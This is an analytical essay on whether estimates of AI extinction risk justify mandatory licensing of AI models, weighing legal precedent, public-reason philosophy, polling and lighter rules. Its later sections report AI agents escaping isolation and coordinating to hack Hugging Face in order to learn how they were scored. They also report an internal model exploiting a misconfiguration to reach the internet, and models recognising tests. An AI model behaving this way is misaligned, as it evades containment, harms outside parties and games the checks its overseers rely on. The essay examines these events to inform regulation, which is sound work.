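European courts also give lawmakers wide discretion on technical subjects, but they look more closely at the evidence. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban in court.

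Pfizer lost a case in 2002 before the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court. The court held that lawmakers need not wait until a danger has been proved or has caused harm. They may also depart from their scientific advisers' conclusions if they explain why and rely on evidence of comparable scientific quality. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific verification. The available data must adequately support the claim that there is a risk, even if they can't settle how large it is.

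This test makes the source of an estimate matter more than its size. A survey of experts doesn't show that their figures rest on data, so a court could treat it as a collection of conjectures. A European legislature would have a better case if it commissioned a scientific assessment of each step towards catastrophe, starting with AI models' measured abilities and actual escapes. The assessment could build on the *International AI Safety Report*. But the later steps, from loss of control to extinction, have the least data. An EU law aimed at large-scale cyberattacks would therefore be easier to defend than one aimed only at extinction, even if both required the same approval.

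In a non-binding communication on the precautionary principle in 2000, the European Commission said officials should identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate it scientifically before taking precautions. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with how they treat similar risks, and open to review as new data arrive. Officials should also consider the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing. The Commission noted that countries already required approval for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which lawmakers treat as dangerous until companies have done the research to show that they are safe. For products outside such schemes, it thought officials might sometimes put the burden of proof on the producer, but not as a general rule.

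World trade law has gone furthest in protecting governments that side with a scientific minority. After the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In its 1998 *Hormones* ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that responsible governments usually follow mainstream science but may in good faith act on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". It thought this especially reasonable when a risk threatens life and seems imminent.

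The 2024 survey showed that researchers worried about AI are more than a fringe. A government that followed them could plausibly say it had relied on qualified sources.

But the EU lost the *Hormones* case. One scientist had estimated that, out of every million women, one would get breast cancer from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The Appellate Body objected that he hadn't based his figure on studies of hormone residues in such meat, and that the studies that did examine them had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. It didn't reject the figure for being too small. The agreement behind the ruling covers food safety and animal and plant health, so it wouldn't govern AI models. But if a trade tribunal reasoned about them in the same way, the government would need research on how the particular systems it wanted to restrict could cause the harm, and Hinton's or Hubinger's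 reputation would not be enough.

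## Whose estimates should count in a democracy

A licensing law that courts uphold can still be unfair to the people it binds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A start-up founder who had to shelve a model because officials shared Hubinger's fears could fairly object that the government had given his beliefs more weight than hers.

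### Reasons that others could accept

The principle belongs to a tradition that philosophers call public reason. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes this as the view that the rules of common life must be justifiable or acceptable to everyone over whom they claim authority. The American philosopher John Rawls, who did much to develop the idea, asks citizens to defend laws with reasons that they sincerely think others could reasonably accept (*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, 1997). A Catholic legislator may have religious motives for a bill, but she also needs reasons that she thinks a Hindu or an atheist could accept.

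*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* quotes Rawls as allowing political justifications to appeal to the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are controversial, so on a strict reading a legislature couldn't use them to justify mandatory approval of AI models.

Tokson replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, taken seriously, would invalidate "a massive swath of current laws" and prevent most new ones. In the 1970s, for example, the makers of lead additives could point to real gaps in the evidence, so the principle would have required the EPA to leave lead in petrol. *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism* (Bellolio 2019) answers a similar objection from a critic, that scientists rarely agree on details, so a rule admitting only consensus science leaves governments with too few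 reasons to act on. Rawls avoided much of this problem by applying public reason mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, and he thought most pollution laws raised neither. Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Rawls by applying their principle to ordinary regulation.

The principle also favours developers in a way that is hard to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, coercion is what usually needs justifying. A licensing law coerces people and a company releasing a model doesn't, so only the law needs justifying. But a bystander who thinks the model might kill her has as much reason to reject the risk as the developer has to reject the law. Reasonable people can also reject the claim that the risk is negligible, which is itself controversial.

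### Reasons that anyone can inspect

A weaker requirement is more plausible. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* distinguishes "shareability", which roughly means that everyone must be able to share the reason for a law, from the weaker "accessibility", which means that everyone must be able to assess the reason by common standards, even if some then reject it. A disputed study of lead in children's blood meets the accessibility requirement, but a private revelation doesn't, because outsiders have no way to check it.

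Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" doesn't pass on its own, because nobody else can inspect how he arrived at it, whereas records of a model breaking out of its test environment pass because others can examine them. The 2022 tournament also does fairly well, because its organisers published the participants' reasons along with their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor read those reasons and concluded that the forecasters' hunches were no more credible than anybody else's. In one scenario, an AI lowered the earth's temperature because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wiped out humanity. In a more reassuring one, AI looked for resources in space and left the earth alone. A supporter of licensing can disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, but she can't object to critics reading the reasons and judging them.

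Even good science can't settle what a legislature should do, because, as Bellolio accepts, scientific arguments need value judgements alongside them. Some of those judgements are hidden in the numbers, such as the choice between a mean and a median. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that scientists who advise policymakers have a moral duty to follow public reason when they make such choices. For AI, I think this means at least giving legislators both the mean and the median and explaining why they differ.

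### How an outsider can choose between experts

A legislator may have access to an argument and still be unable to follow it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson in this position can decide which of two rival experts to believe. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

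A layperson who can't judge technical premises can still watch a debate and notice who answers objections and who avoids them. This is only indirect evidence, since a quick talker may do well with a bad case. Observers haven't been able to pick a winner this way in the AI dispute, because months of argument in the tournament left both sides' views largely unchanged.

Agreement is more complicated than counting heads. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. The reason is clearest in terms of odds:

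$$\frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no danger} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{no danger})} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no danger})}.$$

Suppose a legislator starts out believing there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks any expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. One alarm doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Ten independent alarms double them ten times, to 1,024 to 19, or 98%. But if nine of the ten experts are only repeating the first, she should stay at 9.5%.

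AI experts are somewhere in between. Many AI safety specialists read the same essays and work with the same people, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred strangers would. The researchers in Grace's surveys are more varied, but some had barely thought about the question. If those researchers would have answered 5% whether or not the danger was real, the last fraction in the formula is 1, and their answers shouldn't change the legislator's estimate, however many of them there are.

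Credentials don't help much either. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, but Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger while LeCun says he isn't worried. Getting neural networks to work is also a different skill from predicting how they will affect the world.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust, because laypeople can check predictions they couldn't have made themselves, such as the date of an eclipse. For AI, they can check only short-range forecasts, and forecasters' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their beliefs about extinction.

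### What each group knows

No group is expert on the whole question of human extinction by AI, but each knows something about part of it. Machine-learning researchers understand how people train AI systems and where current methods fail, but most have no special knowledge of how governments and markets respond to a threat. AI safety specialists know the arguments about loss of control best and run many of the experiments in which models deceive their testers or pursue the wrong goal.

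Superforecasters are good at weighing mixed evidence and remembering how often dramatic predictions fail. That should make them useful for judging whether institutions will react in time, but less useful for predicting the pace of AI, which they badly underestimated in 2022. Staff at AI companies have seen unreleased models and internal incident reports. They are the best witnesses to how those models behaved, but this experience doesn't make them authorities on superintelligence.

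A committee could therefore ask staff what happened in tests, researchers whether the fixes will work on larger models, and forecasters how quickly regulators usually respond. It would learn more from those answers than from their estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

Some philosophers think Goldman's task for laypeople, judging which experts are reliable, is hopeless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices can't settle technical questions for themselves, but doubts that they will do much better at judging the experts. This is a serious problem for a voter reading the news. A legislature is better placed, because it can hire its own specialists, question rival witnesses under oath and demand the companies' test results.

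### Interests on both sides

Critics often dismiss the companies' warnings as a way to sell AI or to win rules that suit big firms. In October 2026 Alexander answered both charges, as well as the claim that talk of extinction distracts newspapers from more immediate problems such as plagiarism and water use.

Alexander calls all three "clearly false". He notes that academics with no company ties are also worried, and that the executives' fears are older than their companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei had no job in technology but was already debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Some insiders have also risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

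This is strong evidence that the fears are sincere. It is weaker evidence about why the companies propose particular rules, since an executive can fear extinction and still prefer a law that burdens his competitors. Alexander overstates Hinton's independence by describing him as unaffiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say, but calls them "ideologues" who have talked one another into extreme conclusions within the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear thinking. In Goldman's terms, he denies that their alarms are independent. This criticism is partly convincing for safety specialists and company staff, but much less so for 1,580 conference authors. Karpf also says the insiders want industry to regulate itself, or at most to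 write accords that governments adopt. That does not describe Amodei, who asked in his June essay for outside testing and a government power to block models.

Denying the risk can be profitable too. LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, and any developer would lose sales while its model waited for approval. Safety organisations need donors who take the danger seriously. The formula for alarms can be applied to all of them. If a company would have issued the same warning or reassurance whatever the truth, the statement is no evidence either way. Testimony that costs the speaker money deserves more weight. Coxon lost equity that was probably worth millions. Karpf expects Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week, but the new salary is unlikely to make up for that loss.

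The dispute would remain even if everyone with a large financial stake were left out. Unaffiliated academics would still tend to give estimates of 5% or 10%, and superforecasters would give less than 1%.

### The Covid comparison

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, warns that "rushed regulation is bad regulation" and argues that existing law, with modifications, can deal with threats from AI. Lind says President Trump and Lina Khan both take this view. But in the post he quotes, Khan wants governments to pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws".

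In 2020 epidemiologists could estimate how much closing schools would slow the spread of Covid, but their expertise didn't extend to whether that was worth the lost schooling. That choice belonged to politicians, and those who said they were just following the science hid the fact that they were making it. AI researchers likewise have no special authority on how many medicines it is worth delaying for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

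But the comparison with Covid is a poor reason to dismiss the warnings. Covid killed millions of people, so the experts were right that it was dangerous, whatever one thinks of the lockdowns. They could also check their models against new deaths every week. AI researchers can't check their extinction estimates this way, so there is less reason to defer to them, but for the same reason a government can't wait for the death toll to show who was right.

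### What the public wants

In a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the pace too fast.

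CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's resignation, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

This mood seems to predate Coxon's post and the executives' warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said "too quickly" in February. Another 16% were "not sure", and the share was 75% among those who chose a pace, so the September figure doesn't show that alarm is growing. In a February–March survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

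The wording of the question also matters. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Favouring such a pause is much closer to supporting an approval regime than answering "too fast" is, and the result is hard to square with the CBS finding that people don't want to stop. Respondents to the institute's survey also preferred scientific organisations and government regulators to technology companies for deciding how AI develops. They might have less confidence in the politicians in charge of the regulators, since 39% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

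### Consent and evidence

If most voters would accept more expensive or delayed AI products in exchange for more safety, a legislature has a good answer to the complaint that it is imposing the fears of a few researchers on everyone. But people can't agree to a sacrifice they haven't been told about, and the AP-NORC question about pace mentioned none. A pollster could ask whether people would pay $147 a year, each American's share of the $50 billion regime in the earlier example, or wait another year for new medicines.

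Some of the burden of mandatory approval would also fall on a minority, such as companies that rely on openly released models. Most voters will never train or modify a model, so those who support approval are partly agreeing to burden other people. Legislatures often impose such burdens, but they owe the people who bear them a hearing and an explanation.

Public opinion, whether worried or indifferent, is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. If the 64% rose to 90% next month, no model would be any more likely to escape human control. Most respondents know about the danger from the news or from films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, brought up *The Terminator* and added, "I don't know where it's going to land." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which is a good reason to want a say in AI policy but doesn't affect the probability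 of extinction.

Experts' estimates of how large the risk is should count for more than voters' estimates, to the extent that the experts can show evidence for them. But an AI researcher should have no more say than any other voter in how much risk is acceptable. The people who would bear the risk and receive the benefits have the best claim to decide whether, for example, faster medical progress is worth a 1% chance of catastrophe.

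## Whether the estimates support approval rather than lighter rules

A legislature that considers the risk of an AI catastrophe serious enough to act on still has to choose how to act. A high estimate of that risk supports mandatory approval, but it also supports lighter rules such as disclosure, audits, liability or a power to block dangerous models. Supporters of approval therefore have to show that it would remove enough additional risk to justify going beyond the lighter rules.

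### What the last step has to add

At the value of a statistical life used earlier, eliminating the whole risk of extinction would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year to Americans if the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were right, and about $215 billion if the superforecasters were. The shares and costs in this comparison are invented, and the amounts are in billions of dollars a year:

| Rule | Share of catastrophes averted | Cost | Net benefit, experts' estimate | Net benefit, superforecasters' estimate |
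|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 2% | 2 | 32 | 2.3 |
| Audits and a power to block | 5% | 10 | 75 | 0.8 |
| Approval | 6% | 50 | 52 | −37 |

On the experts' estimate, a power to block is better than mandatory approval, because moving from the first to the second would add $17 billion in safety benefits at an extra cost of $40 billion. Approval would be the better choice only if it averted more than about 7.4% of catastrophes. It is still much better than no rule, so a supporter who made only that comparison would recommend it. On the superforecasters' estimate, the legislature should require audits and nothing stricter.

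So the size of the risk affects how burdensome a rule it can justify. But even someone who accepts the experts' estimate needs to know whether approval would avert 6% of catastrophes or 8%.

### Disclosure, audits and liability

Disclosure works if someone who reads the information can act on it, and if the danger grows slowly enough to give them time. It costs little, so the risk of ordinary accidents and crimes can be enough to justify it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Laws in California, New York and Illinois are based on it. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

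FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's and New York's laws with a federal draft, and explains that the state laws define a catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries or property damage that a single incident could cause. A legislator who thinks AI will never cause extinction could vote for such a law without contradicting that belief.

Audits are worth adding if companies leave things out of their own reports that an outsider could find. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). At the federal level, audits are voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised independent audits and stronger internal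 controls. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, although there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The companies will probably pay these auditors, which worries Ben Lorica, a writer on AI who describes his own p(doom) as low. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities got top ratings. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which uses independent standards to test how products fail. The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's bill would instead have a federal official license and oversee the auditors (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

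Liability makes a developer careful only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $20 billion to society. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $5 billion to its owners, and they have no financial reason to take it if it costs $10 billion. Liability gives developers no incentive to prevent extinction, because no one would be left to sue them.

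Liability can work well for damage of a few billion dollars if a court can trace the harm. Lorica says it can be hard to tell a fault in a model from a mistake by the company using it, and that insurers have little past data for setting premiums. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill intended to help people harmed by AI claim damages from developers.

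### Powers to block, and approval

A power to block AI models is worth having if the government will learn of a danger in time and can still stop the model. The government can stop a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but once the developer has published the weights, an order to withdraw them does little because anyone may have a copy.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had published no text when their talks stalled. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026)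 adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

Anthropic has given lawmakers a draft bill that would grant the government a much narrower power. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the government could act only against a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

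A threshold of fifty deaths is far below extinction, so a lawmaker can support it without any view on extinction risk. But the requirement that harm be "imminent" excludes most of what the extinction surveys measure. An official who was sure that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2100 couldn't use this power unless she could show that one particular model was about to do serious harm.

A shutdown order is useful only if the developer can carry it out. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

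Approval goes further than lighter rules by making the developer wait. The wait is worthwhile only if some models are dangerous in ways that examiners can detect before release, but that the government would discover too late if models could be released unless it stepped in. By early December 2026, one bill in Congress met the definition of an approval regime: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

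Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, although it isn't the one with licensing. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, and models would have to meet federal standards. Londono (2026), arguing for light rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any of these bills would need to survive a possible presidential veto.

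President Trump's policy is harder to classify as either approval or lighter rules. His June executive order asks developers to show the government certain models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. But Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that refusing could bring national-security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation, so developers may feel they have little choice. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

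All of these measures can operate without an extinction estimate, and their sponsors mostly argue from recent events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), mentions both years of hearing about an existential threat to humankind and researchers losing control of rogue agents. Extinction estimates probably matter most to lawmakers deciding whether to go as far as his bill.

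### How approval could lower the risk

Approval and a power to block differ in practice when the examiners haven't finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that such a rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

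If an agency can block a model only before a deadline, developers benefit from a shortage of examiners because the agency may run out of time. Under mandatory approval, the shortage delays developers instead. The delay is expensive, but it gives them a reason to support a bigger budget for the agency and to submit evidence that officials can check quickly.

Approval could also ease competitive pressure. A company that tests its model for three extra months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If both companies need approval and the agency requires the same tests, the careful company loses much less.

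Supporters of mandatory approval often point to the FDA, whose approval process makes drug companies run trials they might otherwise skip. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, defines approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on experiments the regulator requires. The experiments are as important to that definition as the licence, and a legislature that copied only the licence would lose much of what makes drug regulation work.

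### How it could fail or backfire

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI. Officials would struggle to define the product, since a developer can update a model or connect it to new tools after the tests, whereas a pill stays the same. The possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond the people who use the product. Several companies may also share responsibility for one finished system, as when one trains the model and another builds an application with it.

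The lack of a good test is the most serious of these problems. A drug trial can measure whether patients recover or die, but nobody can run a trial that gives a model a real opportunity to seize power, and models increasingly recognise artificial tests. Examiners might then refuse every model, or approve models on evidence that is a poor guide to the danger.

An approval based on a weak test can even raise the risk, because people trust an approved product more. Suppose examiners catch a share $c$ of the dangerous models and let the rest through. If the official stamp leads people to give approved models more access to computers, money or laboratories, and so multiplies the harm from each dangerous model by a factor $k$, approval makes things worse overall when

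$$(1-c) \times k > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad k > \frac{1}{1-c}.$$

If examiners catch 60% of dangerous models, approval reduces total harm unless it makes the ones they miss more than 2.5 times as harmful. If models learn to recognise the tests and examiners catch only 10%, an 11% increase in harm from the missed models would cancel the benefit. These thresholds don't depend on how many models are dangerous, so a higher estimate of catastrophe doesn't change them.

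Developers may also avoid the rule by keeping a model just below the threshold or presenting a new one as a minor update. If the law covers only release, they could keep their best model for internal use, where it might speed up the research that worries Amodei and Pachocki most. That is a strong reason to cover internal deployment, as the SAFE AI Act would.

Approval also gives a lot of power to whoever grants it. The White House review is formally voluntary, but it already shows some of the problems. In August the administration declined to publish its criteria, including which models the review covers and which "trusted partners" get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The criteria were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's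 AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Without published criteria, small developers can't plan for the rules, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are favouring a friendly company. If a few licensed models did most of the country's work, a flaw in one would also affect more people at once.

Whether mandatory approval would drive development abroad depends on whether it covers training or sales. A company that moved its laboratory abroad would escape an American rule on training, but it would still need permission to sell to Americans. Training rules, which are the most useful against accidents inside laboratories, therefore also depend most on other countries adopting similar ones. A sales rule would not stop Americans from downloading a model whose weights a foreign developer has published.

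*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doesn't explain why Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to increase existential risk. Restrictions could increase it in the ways described here, but that doesn't make an increase likely. A legislature can prevent some of these problems, for instance by publishing the criteria, but it can't create a valid test by passing a law.

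### What the break-in at Hugging Face supports

An argument for approval can be made without extinction estimates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

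The break-in shows, without any probability estimate, that AI agents can coordinate and hack a real company unprompted. Examiners can also measure hacking ability. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that the White House finished a set of voluntary tests for it weeks after the break-in. So the argument avoids two of the main objections to the surveys, that the figures have no basis and that examiners would have nothing to check.

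Leaving out extinction also makes the stakes much smaller. Amodei's September warning was about damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If an AI-driven attack costing $300 billion has a 10% chance of happening each year, preventing all such attacks is worth $30 billion a year. The $50 billion approval regime would then fail a cost-benefit test even if it worked perfectly. To break even, a $10 billion power to block would have to prevent a third of the attacks, and a $5 billion narrow approval rule would have to prevent a sixth. Supporters could still defend approval on these grounds, but probably only for a few models with proven dangerous abilities.

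The break-in happened during testing, so it supports rules on how developers contain their models more than it supports approval before release. Lorica, who is generally cautious about regulation, finds such rules the least controversial of all the proposals. He mentions that in September an internal OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. For approval to cover such cases, Congress would have to require developers to get permission before running certain tests or giving a model certain tools.

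ARI's September letter to the Senate cites the summer's events as evidence of both catastrophic and existential risk. Those events are much stronger evidence of catastrophic risk than of existential risk.

The break-in, like an expert's alarm, is evidence of extinction risk only to the extent that it was more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Many sceptics about extinction, including superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, already expected serious AI accidents, so one break-in gives them little reason to change their minds. People who felt reassured mainly because they believed developers could isolate their models have much more reason to change theirs.

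The agents' apparent motive is also ambiguous evidence. Researchers who worry about AI have long argued that a system could do great harm without hostility, because the harm helped it achieve some other goal. Breaking into a company to learn about a scoring system fits that description. But an agent whose goal ends with the evaluation has little reason to seek lasting control of anything.

After an incident at a reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely it was to lead to core damage, given which safety systems failed and which still worked. An investigator could ask similar questions about AI agents, such as whether they could have copied themselves to computers outside the developer's control, kept running after a shutdown order, or paid for more computing power. The answers would show how many steps remained between the incident and something much worse, but they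 wouldn't produce a reliable probability of extinction, because nobody has failure rates for the barriers to these actions.

### Rules for a legislature that cannot settle the estimate

A narrow rule is easier to defend to people who think catastrophe is unlikely, because it imposes a smaller burden. Congress could require approval only for models that tests show can hack or help build biological weapons, and rely on audits for the rest. It could also limit approval to steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

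Regulators could also reduce delay by licensing developers instead of each model. A 2023 Senate framework published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would have made licences depend on a company's programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. A licensed company could then release several models without waiting for approval each time, and the regulator could suspend the licence if the company's testing proved careless. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so the regulator would need a separate power to block individual models.

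American draft bills have already included expiry dates, though not for approval. In June Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* adds that CAISI would evaluate frontier models, also for three years.

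The expiry date of an approval law should depend on when evidence about the law will be available. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start only after 18 months. If Congress wrote an approval law with that delay and a three-year limit, it would have at most 18 months of experience with the law when it had to decide on renewal. It could instead count the three years from the agency's first decision. Congress should also choose what happens after expiry. If a power to block models replaced the approval requirement, the country would keep some protection even if Congress deadlocked over renewal.

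A trigger postpones the heavier rule until something specific has happened. Anthropic's draft has a trigger for blocking a model. An outside evaluator who finds an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds must report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, so a danger that appears on the first day of a long assessment could go unreported for weeks. A trigger for mandatory approval could come earlier, before harm is imminent, when evaluators find a dangerous ability such as self-copying in any company's model.

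The wording of the trigger matters because vague terms are hard to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident. Lorica worries that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would have the same problem, since developers already use coding agents to improve their training systems. A trigger based on a measured result is easier to enforce, though a developer might train a model to score just below the limit. Serious incidents are harder to disguise but may come too late, so a law could use both as triggers.

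A trigger for mandatory approval is of little use if the agency starts hiring examiners only after the trigger is met. Audits can train people and improve the tests before approval is required. Carpenter and Ezell similarly recommend learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better evaluation methods.

Congress could use the same approach to decide whether to keep an approval law. It could require the agency to record every dangerous model that the examiners stopped after the auditors passed it. These records would be direct evidence of what approval adds to the lighter rules. The agency would also have to record faults that developers fixed while preparing for the examination, because otherwise a law that made developers more careful would look ineffective.
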